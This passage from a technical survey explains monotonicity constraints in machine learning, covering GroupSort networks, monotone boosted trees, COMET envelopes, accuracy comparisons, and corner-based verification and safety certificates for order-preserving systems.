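To keep g within its limits, the program rescales the weights of each layer so that a change in one input changes g's output by at most λ times as much. The limit has to apply to each slope separately. A more common method limits the length of the whole vector of slopes, but that would prevent g from having a slope of −λ in two inputs at once, so f could never be nearly flat in both at the same point.

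ReLU units weaken many of the changes that pass through them, and under such tight limits a ReLU network with λ = 1 can't even represent |x|. Nolte and colleagues therefore use GroupSort, which sorts the values within small groups of units and passes every change on at full strength. Their design can approximate any monotone function whose slopes stay between 0 and 2λ in the monotone inputs and between −λ and λ in the others. The user has to choose λ, and too small a value excludes the right function. The limit also prevents the sudden jumps that monotonicity alone allows.

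The LHCb experiment at CERN's Large Hadron Collider has used this design since 2022 to decide in real time which particle collisions to record. The collider's experiments produce over 100 terabytes of data per second, so they must discard most of it. Physicists are especially interested in unusual events but can't train a network on physics nobody has seen. With a monotone network, an event that is more extreme in the chosen measurements never scores lower than an otherwise identical one, even far outside the training data.

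### Monotone constraints in boosted trees

Banks often use gradient-boosted decision trees instead of neural networks. A tree sorts applicants with a series of questions, such as whether their income is above $40,000, and gives everyone in the same final group the same value. Boosting adds up the values from many small trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. If every tree is monotone in income, so is the sum. The popular libraries XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost let the user set the direction of monotonicity for each numerical feature.

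It isn't enough to reject splits that give the higher-income group the lower value, because later splits divide both groups further. Auguste, Smirnov and Malory (2020), in *A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees*, describe how LightGBM handled this at the time and propose two less restrictive methods. Their numerical example works as follows when the score must rise with income:

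1. The first split gives low earners 0.3 and high earners 0.6.
2. The second divides the high earners by debt, with 0.5 for those with high debt and 0.8 for those with low debt.
3. The third divides the low earners at the same level of debt. The data suggest 0.7 for those with low debt.

LightGBM used the midpoint of the first two values, 0.45, as an upper limit for all low earners and a lower limit for all high earners, so it cut the 0.7 for low earners with low debt to 0.45. The faster of the two new methods uses the lowest value among the high earners as the upper limit for low earners, which allows 0.5. The slower one compares only groups that can contain applicants with the same debt. This raises the limit for low earners with low debt to 0.8, so they keep their 0.7.

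All three methods guarantee monotonicity, but some give up more accuracy than others. The faster new method took about as long as LightGBM's, while the slower one could take up to twice as long. Since an early split on income restricts everything below it, Auguste and colleagues also discouraged such splits near the top of a tree. On census data, their best combination gave a training objective up to 1% lower than LightGBM's method did in the early stages, but only about 0.1% lower later.

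### Penalties, counterexamples and envelopes

The penalty training that Liu and colleagues used in the previous section minimises

prediction error + μ × average of max(0, −slope)²,

where the average covers randomly chosen inputs and μ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the exact check that followed it, this would guarantee nothing. The network may still fall between the sampled inputs, and training trades the penalty off against accuracy. Suppose the data favour a slope of s = −1 and the error is (s + 1)². With the penalty added, the total is lowest at s = −1/(1 + μ). For μ = 100 that is about −0.01, and no finite μ brings it to zero. The same trade-off may explain why the lowest slopes in Liu and colleagues' early runs always ended up slightly negative.

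*Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues, 2020) presents COMET, a tool that guarantees monotonicity by correcting each prediction rather than restricting the network. For an input x, it runs the same search as the one-person check in the previous section, over inputs that are no higher than x in the monotone features and equal to x in the others, and returns the highest output. This corrected function, called the upper envelope, is monotone because raising x only adds inputs to the comparison, which can't lower the maximum. The lower envelope similarly returns the lowest output among inputs that are at least as high as x in the monotone features and equal to x in the others.

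For the network that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 on [0, 2], the upper envelope rises to 1 and stays there. The lower envelope is 0 everywhere, because the output at x = 2 is 0. Both are monotone, but the lower envelope is useless, so COMET picks the envelope that fits the training data better.

When several features are monotone, COMET has to search over them jointly. In the table of felonies and misdemeanours, the risk is 0.8 with neither offence, 0.5 with either one and 0.6 with both. If COMET lowered only one feature at a time, it would raise the risk for one offence to 0.8 but leave the risk for both at 0.6, which still violates monotonicity. A joint search for the case with both offences also checks the case with neither, so it returns 0.8.

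Each prediction now requires running a solver, which took up to a few seconds in the experiments. Searching the whole input space for the worst violating pair took 48 minutes for a single feature, because neither input was fixed. The time per prediction grows with the size of the network, so this method suits a loan decision better than a controller that must react within milliseconds. The guarantee also depends on the solver finding the true maximum.

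COMET can also use counterexamples during training. For each training point, it finds the inputs that determine the two envelopes, gives them plausible labels and trains the network on them. For a yes-or-no question, the label is the original point's, and for a numerical one, it is an average of the predictions involved. This reduced the number of test points with violations by 62% on average but seldom removed all violations. Sivaraman and colleagues therefore also use the envelope after training, and only the envelope guarantees monotonicity.

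### What the constraint costs in accuracy

The table combines published results from Sartor et al. and Krasnov et al. on four shared datasets. The first three columns show accuracy, and the last shows the mean squared error in predicting a car's miles per gallon, where lower is better.

| Design | COMPAS | Loan defaults | Heart disease | Car fuel economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 68.5% | 63.7% | – | – |
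| Min-max network | 67.8% | 64.9% | 75% | 10.1 |
| Deep lattice network | 67.9% | 65.1% | 86% | 13.3 |
| Non-negative weights, S-shaped units | 69.3% | 65.2% | 89% | 10.3 |
| Penalty followed by an exact check | 68.8% | 65.2% | – | – |
| COMET | – | – | 86% | 8.8 |
| Bounded slopes plus a linear term | 69.3% | 65.4% | 90% | 7.6 |
| Smooth min-max network | 69.5% | 65.4% | 89% | 7.5 |
| Sartor and colleagues' network | 69.5% | 65.4% | 94% | 7.3 |
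| Krasnov and colleagues' network | 69.6% | 65.5% | 90% | 6.7 |

The newer designs do better, but on COMPAS and loan defaults less than two percentage points separate the best from the worst. The last figure in the table is also uncertain, with a standard deviation of 4.2. For someone choosing among the newer designs, ease of training and the form of the guarantee probably matter more than these differences.

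Every model in the table is monotone, so the table can't show how the constraint affects error, but Sivaraman and colleagues also compared their models with unconstrained networks. On fuel economy, the unconstrained network had an error of 9.3. The envelope alone raised it to 9.6, and the envelope combined with counterexample training lowered it to 8.8. On house prices, the error fell from 14.4 to 11.1 when crime was the monotone feature. The results varied by two or three units between runs, so the gains are only suggestive, but they are plausible because a correct constraint stops a network from fitting noise.

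In the most systematic comparison, *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, Koklev (2025) trained boosted trees with the three libraries on five credit datasets, with and without constraints. The main measure was AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. On the largest dataset, with more than a million loans, the constraints lowered AUC by 0.1% on average. On German consumer loans, the test set of 300 was too small to show whether the constraints raised or lowered AUC.

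Monotonicity constraints made predictions worse on a dataset of Polish companies, where Koklev constrained 41 of 64 financial ratios. AUC, which measures only ranking, fell by 2.4%, while the squared error of the predicted probabilities rose by 12.9%. A bank that checked only the ranking would have missed most of the harm to its probability estimates. Koklev suggests that the constraints may conflict with the true relationships. Financial ratios often share a numerator or denominator, so changing one while holding the others fixed may describe companies that rarely exist. An engineer should therefore compare the model with and without each group of constraints, and measure the quality of the probabilities as well as the ranking.

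### Two evaluations instead of a search

Monotonicity also makes some safety properties very easy to check, because a network that is monotone in every input takes its extremes over a box at the lowest and highest corners. Consider

y = max(0, x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂)

for x₁ between 0.2 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.5. The first term rises with both inputs. The second unit's output falls as they rise, but the formula subtracts it, so y is monotone. At the lowest corner, (0.2, 0.1), y = 0 − 0.7 = −0.7. At the highest, (0.6, 0.5), y = 0.6 − 0 = 0.6. The output range is therefore exactly −0.7 to 0.6.

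This proves the property y ≤ 0.7 and refutes y ≤ 0.5, with (0.6, 0.5) as the counterexample. Two evaluations are therefore a complete verifier for limits on one output over a box, even when the box has 100 inputs and 2¹⁰⁰ corners. For an input that should lower the output, such as debt, the low end of its range is used to find the maximum output and the high end to find the minimum.

If the network is monotone in only some inputs, the verifier still has to search over the others. In the COMPAS example, four features are monotone, so the search would cover the remaining nine. Properties that compare two outputs, such as the aircraft property about "clear of conflict", are also harder to verify because the difference between two monotone scores may not be monotone.

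### Networks made of two monotone parts

Most networks can't be monotone, because the task itself isn't. A steering controller, for instance, has to turn left in some situations and right in others. Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, extend the corner method to such tasks with a network that subtracts one monotone part from another:

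f(x) = p(x) − q(x).

Both p and q are networks with non-negative weights. Over a box with lowest corner a and highest corner b, every output of p − q lies between p(a) − q(b) and p(b) − q(a).

Many functions that are not monotone can be written as the difference of two monotone functions. If the slopes of f never go below −K, then adding the linear term K × (the sum of the inputs) to f gives a monotone function, as in the earlier linear-term trick. Subtracting that term, which is also monotone, gives back f.

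The same function can be split in many ways, and some splits give much better bounds than others. Fingerhut and colleagues' example is the function that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 on [0, 2]:

| p(x) | q(x) | Bounds on f |
|---|---|---|
| x | 2 max(0, x − 1) | −2 to 2 |
| min(x, 1) | max(0, x − 1) | −1 to 1 |

The true range is 0 to 1, so even the better bounds are twice as wide as necessary. No other split can give narrower bounds. Fingerhut and colleagues prove that the width is always at least the total amount the output can rise and fall as the inputs increase, which here is 1 + 1 = 2. Cutting the interval at x = 1 removes the excess width, because the second split then gives exactly 0 to 1 on each half.

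Training can favour good splits by adding the width of the bounds to the loss. This takes two extra evaluations per example, because the width depends only on the two corners. On a model of connected water tanks, a small penalty reduced the bounds from 1.88 times the width of the true range to almost exactly that width, while accuracy (R²) stayed above 0.999. A penalty 100 times as strong lowered accuracy to 0.86, because once the bounds nearly matched the true range, the network could narrow them further only by responding less to its inputs.

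Fingerhut and colleagues compared several ways of bounding the same eight-layer networks, which had learned a function of one input:

| Method | Width of bounds (true range = 1) | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Two corners | 1.05 | 0.21 ms |
| Interval bounds | 1.05 | 2.35 ms |
| CROWN (linear bounds) | 1.26 | 54 ms |
| α-CROWN (linear bounds with adjusted slopes) | 1.002 | 4.3 s |

Interval bounds match those from the corner method because all the units in each part reach their extremes at the same corner, which avoids the usual looseness of intervals within a part. The corner method's speed matters most when a program needs bounds thousands of times, as in training or following a controlled system step by step.

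The method does poorly on shallow networks. With two layers, its bounds were almost six times as wide as the true range, while an older method's were only 8% too wide. The tests covered up to 100 inputs, but only for predicting numbers, not for classification. The multi-step test also used an order-preserving system with a constant input, which is a favourable case.

### Certifying large systems that preserve order

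Corner checks are most powerful when the controlled system itself preserves order. Suppose two stretches of road have traffic densities x₁ and x₂, which change at each step according to

x₁′ = 0.5x₁ + 0.2 and x₂′ = 0.4x₁ + 0.5x₂.

Both densities start at 1 or less and must never exceed 1.2. From the highest starting state, (1, 1), the next state is (0.7, 0.9). Every lower state leads to a next state no higher than this, so one simulated step proves that they stay at or below 1 forever.

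Alavi and colleagues, whose certificates for such systems were introduced earlier, need a monotone network that can describe non-convex safe regions. A ReLU network with non-negative weights can describe only convex regions, which rules out a region such as "at least one of the two roads is below 0.3". Their Max-Monotone network has several branches and outputs the lowest branch value. Each branch takes the maximum of several linear functions with non-negative weights and passes it through a small monotone network with one input. The full network can approximate any reasonably smooth monotone function.

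The program divides the state space into boxes and checks only their corners. For a starting box, the certificate's value at the highest corner must be below a threshold. For a forbidden box, the value at the lowest corner must be above the threshold. For every other box, if the value at the lowest corner is below the threshold, the value after one step from the highest corner must also be below it. The training loss is the sum of the violations of these conditions. The proof is complete when this loss reaches zero, whereas a zero penalty on sampled slopes does not complete a proof.

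| System | State variables | Simulator calls | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interacting populations | 2 | 9 | 5 s |
| Interacting populations | 100 | 107 | 10 s |
| Interacting populations | 2,000 | 2,301 | 62 s |
| Motorway traffic | 1,000 | 151,001 | 9 min |
| Ribosome flow (protein production) | 500 | 8,001 | 62 min |

One of the comparison methods took 48 seconds on the population model with two variables and failed to finish within 12 hours with three. Run time also depends on more than size. A ribosome model with 1,000 variables took almost four hours, far longer than the population model with 2,000.

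If training doesn't reach a loss of zero, the program divides the boxes further or looks several steps ahead, but it may still stop without an answer. The number of simulator calls grows in proportion to the number of variables only if the number of boxes doesn't grow as variables are added.

Alavi and colleagues note that any system can be embedded in a larger one that preserves order, by separating the influences that push a variable up from those that push it down. This resembles splitting a network into two monotone parts and can loosen the bounds in the same way. The method also assumes that every state above a forbidden one is forbidden. That assumption suits traffic density or drug concentration, but not an obstacle in the middle of a room, because a robot can be safe on either side of it.
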